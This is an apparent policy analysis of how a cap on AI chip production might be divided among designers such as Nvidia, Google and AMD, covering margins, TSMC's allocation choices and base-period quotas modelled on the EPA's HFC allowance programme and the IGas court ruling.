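Google buys GPUs for two reasons, and a quota would help with only one of them. First, Google doesn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centres, according to an industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI. A larger TPU quota would let it replace some of the GPUs it uses to make up the shortfall. Second, Google rents computers to other companies, and Nvidia's chips are still the most popular choice among those customers. A customer whose software runs on Nvidia GPUs would not accept TPUs just because Google had a quota for them.

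More than half of Nvidia's scarcity rent, the extra it could charge under a cap, would come from a handful of hyperscalers, most of which design chips themselves. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Unequal costs and margins

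Real designers don't all earn a margin of 20 on a price of 30. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter to October 2026, so it kept about $75 of every $100 in sales after the cost of what it sold. AMD (2026) reported 54 percent for the second quarter of the year. Broadcom earns an estimated margin of around 60 percent on the TPUs it supplies to Google.

Applying the seller's test to these margins gives each company's break-even quota as a percentage of its output without a cap. If production costs stay the same, that percentage equals the gross margin divided by the sum of the gross margin and the price increase.

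| Company | Gross margin | Price up 10% | Price up 25% | Price up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 75% | 88% | 75% | 60% |
| Broadcom, on TPUs | 60% | 86% | 71% | 55% |
| AMD | 54% | 84% | 68% | 52% |

A low margin makes it easier to break even. When AMD does not make a $100 chip, it gives up $54 of gross profit, while Nvidia gives up $75. If the price then rises to $125, AMD earns $79 on each remaining chip and needs fewer of them than Nvidia does to recover its losses. Broadcom would have no quota if the law gave the TPU allowance to Google. It would still lose 60 cents of gross profit on every dollar of lost TPU sales and would have good reason to ask Google for a higher price on the rest.

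These margins are averages over everything each company sells. That matters little for Nvidia, which gets about 93 percent of its revenue from data centres. AMD also sells processors for servers, PCs and games consoles, so its margin on accelerators could be quite different from its average.

Growth can cancel out AMD's advantage. Suppose governments set a quota equal to this year's output. A company then breaks even next year if its price rises by its gross margin multiplied by the growth it would have had. For Nvidia, with a margin of 75 percent and growth of 70 percent, the price would have to rise by about 52 percent. For AMD, with a margin of 54 percent, it would have to rise by 54 percent if output would otherwise have doubled. Such growth is plausible, since AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, although that figure includes server processors.

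Those growth rates measure money or assume that money tracks output. The number of chips grows more slowly, because each new generation does more computing and costs more. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a forecast that shipments of GPUs sold on the open market would grow by 16.1 percent in 2026 and those of custom chips by 44.6 percent. If Nvidia's shipments would otherwise have grown by 16.1 percent, a price rise of only 12 percent would make up for freezing its chip count. The forecast also implies that under a freeze, designers of custom chips would lose more of their expected growth than Nvidia would.

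For a company that uses its own chips, the margin is the money it saves by not buying someone else's. Google's savings are large. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025. Google's purchases from Nvidia, at 9 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, would come to roughly another $18 billion. Yet TPUs supplied most of the computing capacity Google added. This comparison exaggerates the savings because Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment and a TPU can't replace a GPU for every customer. It still suggests that losing the right to make a TPU would cost Google a larger share of the replacement chip's price than the example assumes.

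Microsoft's savings appear to be smaller. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft says its Maia 200 chip delivers 30 percent more performance per dollar than its fastest existing hardware, so the same computing would cost about 23 percent less. The scarcity of chips under the cap would add much more to the value of a Maia quota than these savings would.

#### Costs a designer has already committed to

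The test assumes that a designer saves the production cost of every chip it does not make. Nvidia could not save that cost at short notice because of its commitments to suppliers, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia's cost of sales in that quarter was about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of spending at that rate. Much of the money is for memory due for delivery in Nvidia's fiscal years 2027 to 2029, Financial News reported in August.

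Suppose Nvidia had to pay for the components of all 60 units in the invented market, even though the cap let it make fewer. Its break-even quota would rise from 30 units to 36. That is 60 percent of the capped total, the same as its share before the cap, so it would gain nothing from a proportional quota. Nvidia could try to resell the components, but few other buyers need HBM. Announcing the cap three years in advance would avoid most of this cost, because the component contracts would have time to expire. But it would also encourage the stockpiling described earlier.

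### How much of the scarcity rent designers would keep

In the example, the price rises by 20 and the designers keep the whole increase. If suppliers raised their own prices by 10 per chip, the designers' margin would be 30 and Nvidia's break-even quota would rise from 30 units to 40. If suppliers took the full 20, Nvidia would need 60 units, the whole cap, to break even.

Memory makers have recently taken some of Nvidia's margin. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 75 percent in the quarter to July 2026 to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter to January 2027, before settling at 72 to 73 percent. Financial News reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed memory prices and said that building AI data centres was the main cause of the memory shortage. If Nvidia's prices stayed the same, a fall from 75 to 71.5 percent would mean a 14 percent rise in its costs. Nvidia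 does not intend to absorb all of this increase. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

But the memory shortage is a poor guide to what suppliers could charge under a cap. Designers now want more chips than the available memory allows, so memory makers can charge high prices. If governments capped chip output below what the memory factories could support, quotas would be scarce instead of memory, and some of those factories would stand idle. The three HBM makers would then compete for fewer orders and might cut their prices, which would increase the designers' gain. TSMC has far less competition and would be better able to raise its prices.

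Large customers could also keep part of the rent. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by Epoch AI, found that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less than smaller cloud companies for servers with recent Nvidia chips. Nvidia has supported and invested in smaller cloud companies to avoid depending on a few powerful buyers. AMD depends more heavily on such buyers. The research firm Omdia estimates that Meta made about half of all 2024 purchases of AMD's main AI chip and Microsoft made 30 percent, though Epoch AI treats these figures as the high end. Under a cap, however, these customers would have fewer alternatives they could threaten to switch to.

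A shortage also lets the owners of chips charge more to rent them out. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which gives demand from OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Nvidia's gross margin rose by only 1.4 percentage points in the year to October. This is consistent with cloud companies collecting much of the gain from the shortage, but it does not prove it, because a seller whose prices and costs rise by the same percentage earns more dollars per chip at the same gross margin.

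### When competitors are short of chips

Higher rental prices would offset part of Google's loss. The example assumes that Google bears the whole cost of having fewer and more expensive chips, which is 400. But about half of Google's computing capacity for machine learning goes to its cloud business, Epoch AI reports. If Google could pass on the full cost increase for that half, its loss as a user would fall from 400 to 200. With a quota of 12 units, it would lose 120 overall instead of 320, and its break-even quota would fall from 20 units to 15. A company that rented out all its chips on these terms would break even with 10 units, the same as a chip seller with the same output.

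A cap on new chips would also make the chips already in data centres more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (the four in the table and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. In the invented market, suppose Google also rented out 16 older units, each as useful as a new one. If each gained 20 in value, the total gain would cover the 320 Google lost in the first year. The gain would not repeat every year, and the older chips would wear out.

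Hyperscalers would not share equally in these gains. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists three main uses for their chips: renting them to other companies, running their own AI laboratories, and improving products such as search and advertising. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the three largest cloud companies, but Meta has no cloud business and has signed contracts to rent computers from Google and others. Meta would therefore pay more for both the GPUs it buys and the computers it rents, with no cloud customers to pass the cost on to.

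Google might accept a loss on chips if the shortage hurt its competitors more. In the example, everyone else's use falls from 75 units to 45. To make up for a loss of 320, Google would need about 11 in additional business for each of the 30 units that other companies went without. If its cloud customers paid half of its loss as a user, 4 per unit would be enough. Gains of that size are plausible if the missing chips would have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic.

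They might well have gone to someone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. The total was probably less than half even with xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta included. The rest went to smaller AI developers, recommendation systems and many other uses. Under a cap, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep growing for a while by outbidding those users, if their own revenue kept pace. Google's laboratory would then face much the same competitors as before, and the companies short of chips would mostly be ones it hardly competes with.

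Google's lead in chips is also larger than that of its laboratory, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's capacity, or under 2 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million. DeepMind could extend its lead by taking over chips that Google now rents to customers, but Google would then lose that rent when rents were highest.

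Anthropic makes this choice even harder because it is both a competitor of DeepMind and a TPU customer. It rents TPUs from Google and had ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom by early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Google would have to give up the extra revenue from these TPUs to gain a competitive advantage.

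## Division by the chip manufacturer when no designer quotas are set

The calculations so far are for a system in which each designer holds a quota. Governments could instead cap the output of factories or countries without setting quotas for designers. TSMC might then be allowed to make ten million accelerators a year, and it would choose whose designs to make. Nvidia, Google and AMD would have no legal right to a share and would depend on their contracts and their importance to TSMC as customers.

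If governments agreed only on a total, chip manufacturers would divide it by default. This would require no new institution, because manufacturers already divide scarce capacity among their customers. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that its supply met only about 70 percent of demand, according to *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026). The real gap may be smaller, since buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need.

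### How suppliers divide capacity today

Designers usually give a foundry forecasts long before they place firm orders. TSMC now works with customers up to three years ahead, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2025 that companies supplied by TSMC's customers had also asked TSMC directly for capacity. Google could do the same, even though Broadcom places the orders for its TPUs.

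Some customers pay TSMC in advance to keep a specified amount of capacity. TSMC's 2024 annual report, quoted by the newsletter TechSoda, calls these payments "temporary receipts". They totaled NT$291.1 billion that year, about $9 billion. TSMC hardly needs the money, since its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* show NT$3.13 trillion in cash, more than ten times as much. Prepayments are probably more useful to TSMC as evidence that a customer will buy the chips, because a company that has already paid is less likely to cancel.

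Designers also sign supply agreements that last several years. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* put its supply commitments at $95.2 billion in January 2026, and by July they had reached $279 billion. Nvidia's quarterly report (2026) assigned about $92 billion of that to the six months to January 2027, $87 billion to the following year, $88 billion to the year after and $12 billion to later years. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements until it places firm orders, so part of the total represents options to buy.

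The closest relationships involve joint engineering. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that TSMC committed $10 billion in 2013 to build capacity for Apple. TSMC later let Apple's engineers into its laboratories, and in 2016 Apple paid to develop a new packaging process for its phone chips. In return, Apple usually got more than half of the output when TSMC introduced a new generation of chips. A newcomer offering the same price per wafer would find this arrangement hard to match.

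### The shortage of 3-nanometre wafers

The best-documented case of TSMC choosing among customers is the 3-nanometre shortage of 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, March 2026) explains that phone and PC makers were the main users of this process until Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all moved their leading accelerators to it at about the same time. TSMC had not built enough capacity. Its annual investment passed its previous peak only in 2025, and new machines need factory space that takes years to build. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years. Until then, a customer could get more wafers only if another customer gave some up.

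SemiAnalysis calls TSMC the "kingmaker" and says it gave AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics. AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging, so TSMC earns more from each one. AI companies also account for most of TSMC's growth and can show it several years of planned spending. SemiAnalysis projects that AI's share of 3-nanometre output will rise from just under 60 percent in 2026 to 86 percent in 2027, partly because phone makers are moving to the newer 2-nanometre process.

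These are estimates from a firm that sells its models, but TSMC's results are consistent with them. TSMC (2026) reported that revenue from high-performance computing grew by 48 percent in 2025 and revenue from smartphones by 11 percent. The comparison is rough, because the high-performance computing category also includes PC chips and faster growth does not prove that TSMC gave anyone priority.

TSMC can currently meet some extra demand for accelerators by using wafers planned for phones. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to accelerators would let TSMC make about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7s, provided there was enough memory and packaging. Under an output cap, TSMC could still sell spare wafers to Apple, but it could not use Apple's wafers to make more accelerators.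 It would have to choose between Nvidia and Google, and its treatment of phone makers offers little guidance on how it would do so.

### What TSMC would weigh under a fixed total

#### Price

A wafer costs a designer little compared with what the chips on it can earn. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that a 3-nanometre wafer yields about six Rubin GPUs. If TSMC raised the price of a wafer from about $20,000 to about $60,000, each GPU would cost about $6,700 more to make. In the earlier illustration, where the cap added $8,000 to the price of a chip, TSMC would collect most of the scarcity rent and Nvidia would still want every wafer it could get.

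TSMC has not gone nearly that far during the present shortage. Kundojjala and colleagues put its 2025 gross margin at about 59 percent, well below Nvidia's. TSMC may be holding back to keep customers from developing alternatives at Samsung and Intel. Samsung's foundry has already entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, according to Chiam and colleagues.

The unit used to measure the cap would also affect which orders earned TSMC the most. One Rubin GPU uses about as much 3-nanometre silicon as two TPU v7s. If the cap counted chips and TSMC charged everyone the same price per wafer, each Rubin made under the cap would bring in about twice as much wafer revenue as each TPU. If the cap counted H100-equivalents, TSMC would earn the most from designs that used a lot of silicon per unit of computing, so it would have a reason to favour the least efficient chips.

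#### Dependence on one customer

TSMC's experience with Apple shows the risk of relying on a single large buyer. Soon after TSMC built capacity for Apple, Samsung won more than 60 percent of the orders for a later generation of Apple's chips, which the two foundries shared in 2015. If TSMC gave Nvidia nearly all its permitted AI output, Nvidia could demand lower prices by threatening to move its orders to another foundry.

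The credibility of that threat would depend on how governments divided the cap among factories. Nvidia could move production to Samsung or Intel only if they had permission to make enough accelerators. If TSMC held 90 percent of the permitted total, Nvidia could move very little of its production, and TSMC would have less need to keep other AI customers in case Nvidia left. A large American allowance for Intel would make Nvidia's threat more credible.

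#### Relations after the cap

A cap might last only a few years, and TSMC would want customers afterwards. AMD and Google also buy other chips from TSMC, and they would remember how it had treated them. It would have to consider competition authorities too. Regulators in the European Union, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea have already asked Nvidia for information, including how it allocates supply. If TSMC used the cap to shut out Nvidia's competitors, it could expect similar inquiries.

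### Whether TSMC would favour Nvidia

Nvidia can pay more in advance than AMD or a start-up. It had $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities in July 2026. It also makes large commitments to secure future demand. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations connected with OpenAI's leases at a data-centre campus in Ohio that will, with limited exceptions, house only Nvidia's AI systems. Shilov reports that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November. A manufacturer that values predictable orders therefore has strong reasons to put Nvidia first.

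A cap would weaken some of those reasons. TSMC wants long commitments because it has to build factories years before they earn anything. If governments fixed the number of accelerators, TSMC would need little new capacity for them, and Nvidia's willingness to support expansion would matter less to TSMC. It could easily fill its permitted output with orders from several designers.

But TSMC already has Apple as a counterweight to Nvidia, so it does not need AMD or a start-up for that purpose. Apple spent about $24 billion at TSMC in 2025, a fifth of the manufacturer's revenue. Kundojjala and colleagues argue that TSMC can use demand from Apple and from AI companies to maintain its pricing power over both. This makes it less dangerous for TSMC to rely on Nvidia within the AI business. TSMC would still gain from having Google and AMD bid against Nvidia for permitted chips, but they could do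 so with small shares.

The table uses the invented market from the previous section to show how much the manufacturer's choice matters. Designers made 100 units without the cap and can make at most 60 under it. The first three rows show ways TSMC might divide the 60 units, and the last shows what each designer needs to break even if suppliers do not raise their prices. The second row is based on hypothetical contracts for 48 units for Nvidia, 10 for Google and 2 for AMD.

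| TSMC's approach | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut every customer by 40 percent | 36 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Fill existing contracts first | 48 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Supply AMD and others in full, cut the rest | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *Needed to break even* | *30* | *20* | *5* | *5* |

Nvidia at least breaks even in every case, while Google always loses. AMD and the smaller designers gain if TSMC cuts everyone equally but lose if it fills contracts first. If TSMC and other suppliers took half the price increase, Nvidia would need 40 units to break even and would profit only from the contracts.

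TSMC would probably give Nvidia the largest share and keep Google and AMD supplied, since both already buy on a large scale. Nvidia's advantage would be greatest in the first two or three years, while its existing agreements were in force. After that, TSMC could raise prices for all its customers, including Nvidia, because they would be competing for its permitted output.

### The memory makers' part in the division

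SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would have a similar choice if governments capped HBM or gave memory-producing countries their own limits. A designer would then need allocations from both TSMC and a memory maker, and the smaller of the two would determine how many accelerators it could finish. Nvidia is better prepared for this than most designers. It has long-term contracts with all three memory makers, according to a Korean-language report for the news agency Yonhap (Jeong, 2026).

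HBM makers can also use their factories to make ordinary memory. According to Chiam and colleagues, HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. HBM used to earn higher margins, but ordinary memory prices have risen so much that the advantage has disappeared, at least for 2026. Designers that want more HBM will probably have to pay more for it. If a cap covered only accelerators, memory makers could switch spare HBM capacity to ordinary memory, so they would have less reason to cut HBM prices than if that capacity sat idle.

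A smaller designer might still have an opportunity if its chips worked with slower memory, because it could buy stacks that did not meet Nvidia's requirements. Nvidia wants very fast memory for its newest chips, and manufacturers struggle to make enough of it. Micron in particular was behind in March 2026.

### Securing capacity before the cap starts

If TSMC is likely to honour existing contracts, designers have a strong reason to sign them before a cap takes effect. A designer could raise its forecasts as soon as governments began negotiating, prepay for wafers and sign memory contracts covering the cap's first years. It could also pay suppliers to build production lines that only it may use. Nvidia already does this for commercial reasons. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates on which chip packages sit, would expand the capacity dedicated to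 Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Kinsus aims to have the new capacity ready in the third quarter of 2028. AMD could not use those lines, even if TSMC gave it more wafers.

Reserving too much capacity would be expensive if the cap were lower than expected. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 for H20 inventory and purchase obligations after the US government restricted sales to China. But it earned $59.7 billion in net income in a single quarter of 2026, so it could afford a similar loss. Reserving capacity also costs Nvidia little where it can cancel before placing a firm order.

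However, the contracts might not hold, because supply contracts often release a manufacturer from deliveries that a government has forbidden. If every designer had booked ahead, TSMC would have promised more accelerators than it could legally make and would have to decide whose orders to cut. Governments could tell it to ignore contracts signed after a certain date, but they would then be starting to set rules for designers.

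### Why start-ups are worst placed

A start-up has few of the qualities TSMC looks for in a customer. Its orders are small, it has no sales record to support its forecasts, and it can't prepay billions of dollars. TSMC's engineers would have to spend time on a design that might never sell in quantity. Even Apple was already one of the world's largest phone makers when it persuaded TSMC to build its chips.

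TSMC takes on new customers when it has room. Kundojjala and colleagues count 4 customers at Fab 18, its main 3-nanometre site, in 2020 and 45 in 2025, but those were years of rapid expansion. Under a cap, TSMC could make accelerators for a start-up only by making fewer for Nvidia or Google, and it would earn little extra by switching.

OpenAI would have an easier time than most newcomers because its chip comes through Broadcom, already a large TSMC customer. Broadcom could give OpenAI part of its own allocation, though Google and Meta would want it too. A start-up without such a partner might have to license its design to a company that could get it made. Groq, which designs accelerators, has already licensed technology to Nvidia, and Nvidia's accounts show $2.9 billion in payments to Groq in the six months to July 2026. Groq may have had other reasons for the deal, but under a cap more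 start-ups could find that they can get their chips made only through an established designer.

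## Quotas based on past output

Governments that did not want TSMC to choose could give each designer the share of output it already had. A regulator would pick a base period, meaning the years whose output counts, and apply one formula:

quota = cap × (the designer's base-period output / all designers' base-period output)

Suppose the cap is 10 million H100-equivalents a year and designers together made 20 million during the base period. A designer that made 2 million of those would get a tenth of the cap, or 1 million a year. The quotas always add up to the cap, and every designer takes the same percentage cut from its base-period output.

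In the invented market used earlier, the formula cuts every designer's output by 40 percent and gives Nvidia 36 units, Google 12 and AMD 6. TSMC could choose the same split, but under the formula each designer would be entitled to its share, and Nvidia could not take AMD's share by paying TSMC more or signing a longer contract.

Under a formula based on past output, each company's quota depends on which years the regulator counts, whether it averages all of them or only the company's best, and whether the company must still be making the product. American regulators have had to make these choices publicly for an environmental programme and then defend them in court.

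### How the United States divides refrigerant gases

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that carry heat in many air conditioners and refrigerators, are greenhouse gases hundreds to thousands of times as potent as carbon dioxide. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires the US to cut its production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. The cap is 90 percent of a historical baseline until 2023, 60 percent from 2024 to 2028, 30 percent from 2029 to 2033, and eventually 15 percent. Anyone who produces or imports HFCs needs allowances for them.

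Congress fixed the total and left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to divide it. In the rule for 2024 to 2028, EPA (2023) averages each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, which need not be consecutive. Each company then receives a share of the available allowances equal to its average divided by the sum of all companies' averages.

For example, an importer that brought in 40, 50 and 60 tonnes in its three best years has an average of 50. If all the companies' averages add up to 1,000, its share is 5 percent, or 30 of every 600 allowances. Companies peaked in different years, so their averages can add up to more than the industry made in a typical year. Dividing each average by the sum of all the averages keeps the total allocation equal to the cap.

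The EPA makes separate calculations for production and for consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. It also weights each gas by its effect on the climate, so a company uses more allowances for a tonne of a potent gas than for a tonne of a mild one. A quota in H100-equivalents would likewise count a fast chip as more than a slow one.

Two further rules deal with companies that have unusual histories. A company with fewer than three years of data gets the average of the years it has. And only companies that produced or imported HFCs in 2021 or 2022 qualify, so that allowances go to businesses ready to use them. (The EPA treated recent newcomers separately.)

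Congress based the national total mainly on 2011 to 2013, with an addition for older refrigerants, while the EPA looks at 2011 to 2019 to set each company's share. A cap on AI chips would also need different years for the total and the shares, because the industry grows so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If that continued, a cap at 90 percent of output two years earlier would allow only about 8 percent of what designers would otherwise make. Governments might want a cut that deep, but they should choose it deliberately rather than copy a percentage from another industry.

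### Why the EPA left out 2020 and 2021

The EPA first used the 2011–2019 window to set allowances for 2022 and 2023, in a rule it had to write within 270 days of the law's passage. For the next five years, some importers and their customers asked it to add 2020 and 2021. They argued that data ending in 2019 no longer reflected the market. Supply-chain trouble had hit everyone, they said, so a company that grew during the pandemic deserved credit for that growth.

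The agency also objected that companies had expected the law. The bill first appeared in 2018, and the House held a hearing on it in January 2020. Because HFCs do not spoil, a company could import more than it needed, sell the surplus later at a higher price, and earn a larger allocation if the regulator counted the years when it stockpiled.

Import data for 2021 fit that explanation well. According to the EPA, imports that year were about 215 percent of their 2020 level, while the largest increase in any earlier year since 2011 was to about 167 percent of the previous year's level. Five companies accounted for about 97 percent of the net increase, and 14 companies at least doubled their imports. The EPA also knew of several companies that began importing in 2021 even though they had little or no history in the business or appeared to have left it.

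The evidence of hoarding in 2020 is much weaker. The critics pointed out that the total supply of HFCs was lower that year than in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with widespread hoarding. The EPA replied that it was odd for imports to have stayed almost level despite the pandemic. The critics also argued that averaging three years would dilute one inflated year. It would, but with both 2020 and 2021 in the window, a hoarder could have had two inflated years among its best three.

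The EPA's other reasons had less to do with gaming. It thought the pandemic had distorted the market, making data from that period a poor guide to a company's normal share. It had also checked the older data more often, though it did not rely heavily on this. Finally, it worried about disrupting companies that had refitted production lines, merged and made import deals based on their first allocations. New base years would have changed every company's share just as the cap fell from 90 to 60 percent of the baseline.

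### IGas goes to court

IGas Holdings imports refrigerant for servicing equipment already in use. It told the EPA that this business had grown in recent years, so a window ending in 2019 favoured companies outside it. When the EPA kept the window, IGas sued. On appeal it asked only to add 2020, the year for which the argument that companies had stockpiled was weaker.

The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy joined the case to defend the rule, and so did the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute. The members of these two trade associations include companies that produce and import HFCs and therefore need allowances. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, filed a brief supporting the rule.

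The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the EPA on 1 August 2025 in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Judge Pan (2025) wrote that the agency could reasonably conclude that 2020 did not represent companies' normal market shares, and that it could reasonably want to avoid disrupting the market. Either reason would have been enough, so the court did not decide whether anyone had stockpiled in 2020. IGas had weakened its argument by calling 2020 "anomalous" in its comments to the agency.

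The ruling gives an American regulator a lot of freedom in choosing the base period. Judges ask whether the agency looked at the relevant data and explained its choice, not whether another period would have been fairer. Pan also held that the EPA did not have to study how much the 2020 data would have changed each company's allocation.

Delay would further weaken a legal challenge. The EPA published the rule in July 2023, and the court heard the case in October 2024 and decided it ten months later. By then the EPA had handed out the allowances for 2024 and 2025. A chip designer with a similar complaint might wait two years for a ruling while its competitors built data centres or customer relationships with the chips it wanted.

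In the same case, a small importer, RMS of Georgia, made the more basic argument that Congress had unconstitutionally given the EPA the power to make law, since the statute does not specify how to divide the allowances. The court disagreed. It reasoned that the EPA could tell what Congress expected, because Congress had modelled the programme on two earlier ones, for older refrigerants, in which the agency divided allowances by market share.

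A law capping AI chips would have no such predecessor. Pan also cites the Supreme Court's view that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decision will affect the whole economy, as an AI chip cap could well do. Congress would be safer writing the formula into the statute, but it would then have to negotiate the base years itself while every designer lobbied it.

### What different base years would give each designer

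The table applies the formula to AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents. It combines Epoch AI's quarterly estimates up to September 2025 with Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of that year. For Amazon, it uses Epoch AI's later, lower estimates. Those range from 200,000 to a million for Amazon's older chips in 2024, and the table uses the middle of that range.

| Base period | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Amazon | Huawei |
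|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 85% | 15% | no data | no data | no data |
| 2024 | 65% | 14% | 11% | 6% | 4% |
| 2025 | 65% | 21% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 2024–2025, total output | 65% | 19% | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| 2023–2025, missing years count as zero | 66% | 19% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| 2023–2025, missing years left out of the average | 62% | 17% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Each designer's best share, 2024 or 2025 | 61% | 19% | 10% | 6% | 4% |

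The figures for 2023 overstate Nvidia's share, which makes them unsuitable for a real allocation. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else. AMD, Amazon and Huawei were also in the market in 2023, but Epoch AI has no estimates for them that year. For 2022, the same data would give Nvidia practically the entire quota.

Nvidia's share of the cap would be about the same with 2024 or 2025 as the base year, because its output grew at about the same rate as the industry's, from 3.3 million H100-equivalents to 8.9 million. The choice matters most to Google and AMD. Moving the base year from 2024 to 2025 would raise Google's share from 14 percent to 21 percent and cut AMD's from 11 percent to 5 percent.

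Under a cap of ten million H100-equivalents, the regulator's choice between two adjacent base years would change AMD's quota by more than 500,000 a year. At the earlier illustration's scarcity rent of $8,000 per H100-equivalent, that difference would be worth over $4 billion a year to AMD.

Google might want an even later base year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, or about 70 percent of its total for 2025. It is less clear whether its share has also risen, since the other designers have grown too.

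#### AMD's bad year

AMD's share fell from about 11 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to under 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Epoch AI attributes the drop to weak customer interest in AMD's new MI325X and to the US government's decision in April 2025 to block exports of the MI308, a chip AMD had designed for China. AMD took an $800 million charge because of the export block. Sales recovered in the third quarter, when AMD released the MI350 series.

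AMD could therefore argue that 2025 was no more typical of its business than 2020 was of the refrigerant trade. The export ban supports that argument better than weak demand for the MI325X, which was an ordinary commercial failure. AMD did not choose the ban, and a 2025 base year would turn a temporary trade restriction into a permanent loss of quota. Nvidia could make a similar complaint about the chips for China that it could not sell. After the IGas ruling, though, an American regulator could reject both complaints as long as it explained why.

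#### Best years in a growing industry

The EPA lets each company use its best three years, which helps companies that had a temporary setback. This would change very little for AI chips, because output has grown so fast that almost every designer's best years are its most recent. Even AMD, which had a poor 2025, sold more computing capacity that year than in 2024 (about 690,000 H100-equivalents against 550,000).

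To help a company in AMD's position, the regulator would have to use each designer's best *share* instead of its best output. The last row of the table shows these shares, scaled down to add up to 100. AMD gets 10 percent, nearly as much as it would get if only 2024 counted. Nvidia's share falls to 61 percent, because it was about the same in both years and the scaling lowers it by four points.

If the regulator adds up output over several years, extending the window back to an early year such as 2022 would have almost no effect on anyone's quota. Nvidia sold roughly 270,000 H100-equivalents that year, or 3 percent of what it sold in 2025.

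#### Companies with short records

If quotas were based on average past output, the EPA's treatment of companies with short records could give a newer company a larger quota than an older one with the same current sales. Suppose two designers each sold 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. One started that year, and the other had sold 10,000 in 2023 and 50,000 in 2024. Under the EPA's method, the newer company's average is 100,000 and the older company's is about 53,000, so the newer company gets almost twice the quota.

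The distortion was probably modest for refrigerants, whose output changed more slowly, but in AI chips it would noticeably change the biggest designers' shares. Nvidia's share in the table drops from 66 to 62 percent when missing years no longer count as zero, because its small 2023 output lowers its average. AMD's and Amazon's averages aren't lowered in the same way, but only because Epoch AI has no 2023 data for them. A regulator could avoid the problem by using a single year or by counting years without output as zero. Either way, OpenAI would get nothing from any base period in the table, since its first chips shipped in late 2026.

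#### Who counts as active

Requiring companies to be active would deny quotas to those that have stopped making accelerators. Intel, for instance, aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, but Epoch AI doubts that it reached even that modest target, and Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory. If Intel stopped making accelerators and still received a quota, it would have no product to use it on.

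The EPA asked only whether a company had produced or imported any HFCs in the qualifying years. A chip designer could pass a test like that with a token batch. A minimum, such as a tenth of the designer's average output, would make the test harder to game, but a start-up between chip generations might fail it. The regulator would also have to decide whether a buyer inherits the record of a company it takes over. If so, Nvidia could add to its quota by acquiring struggling competitors after the base period ended.

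#### How good the records are

The overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips mentioned earlier shows how past output can be misjudged when nobody has to report it. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) had estimated that two groups of data centres held only about half of all Trainium2s. On the old figures, Amazon's share for 2025 would be 9 percent instead of 5, a difference of 400,000 H100-equivalents a year under a cap of ten million.

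The EPA started with much better data. HFC suppliers already reported to it under a greenhouse gas programme, and it asked them several times to check and correct their figures. After those corrections and its own review, the EPA changed the national consumption baseline by less than half a percent. Factory records could provide comparable data on AI chips, but governments would need legal access to them, including records from years before the law existed.

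### Raising output before the base period closes

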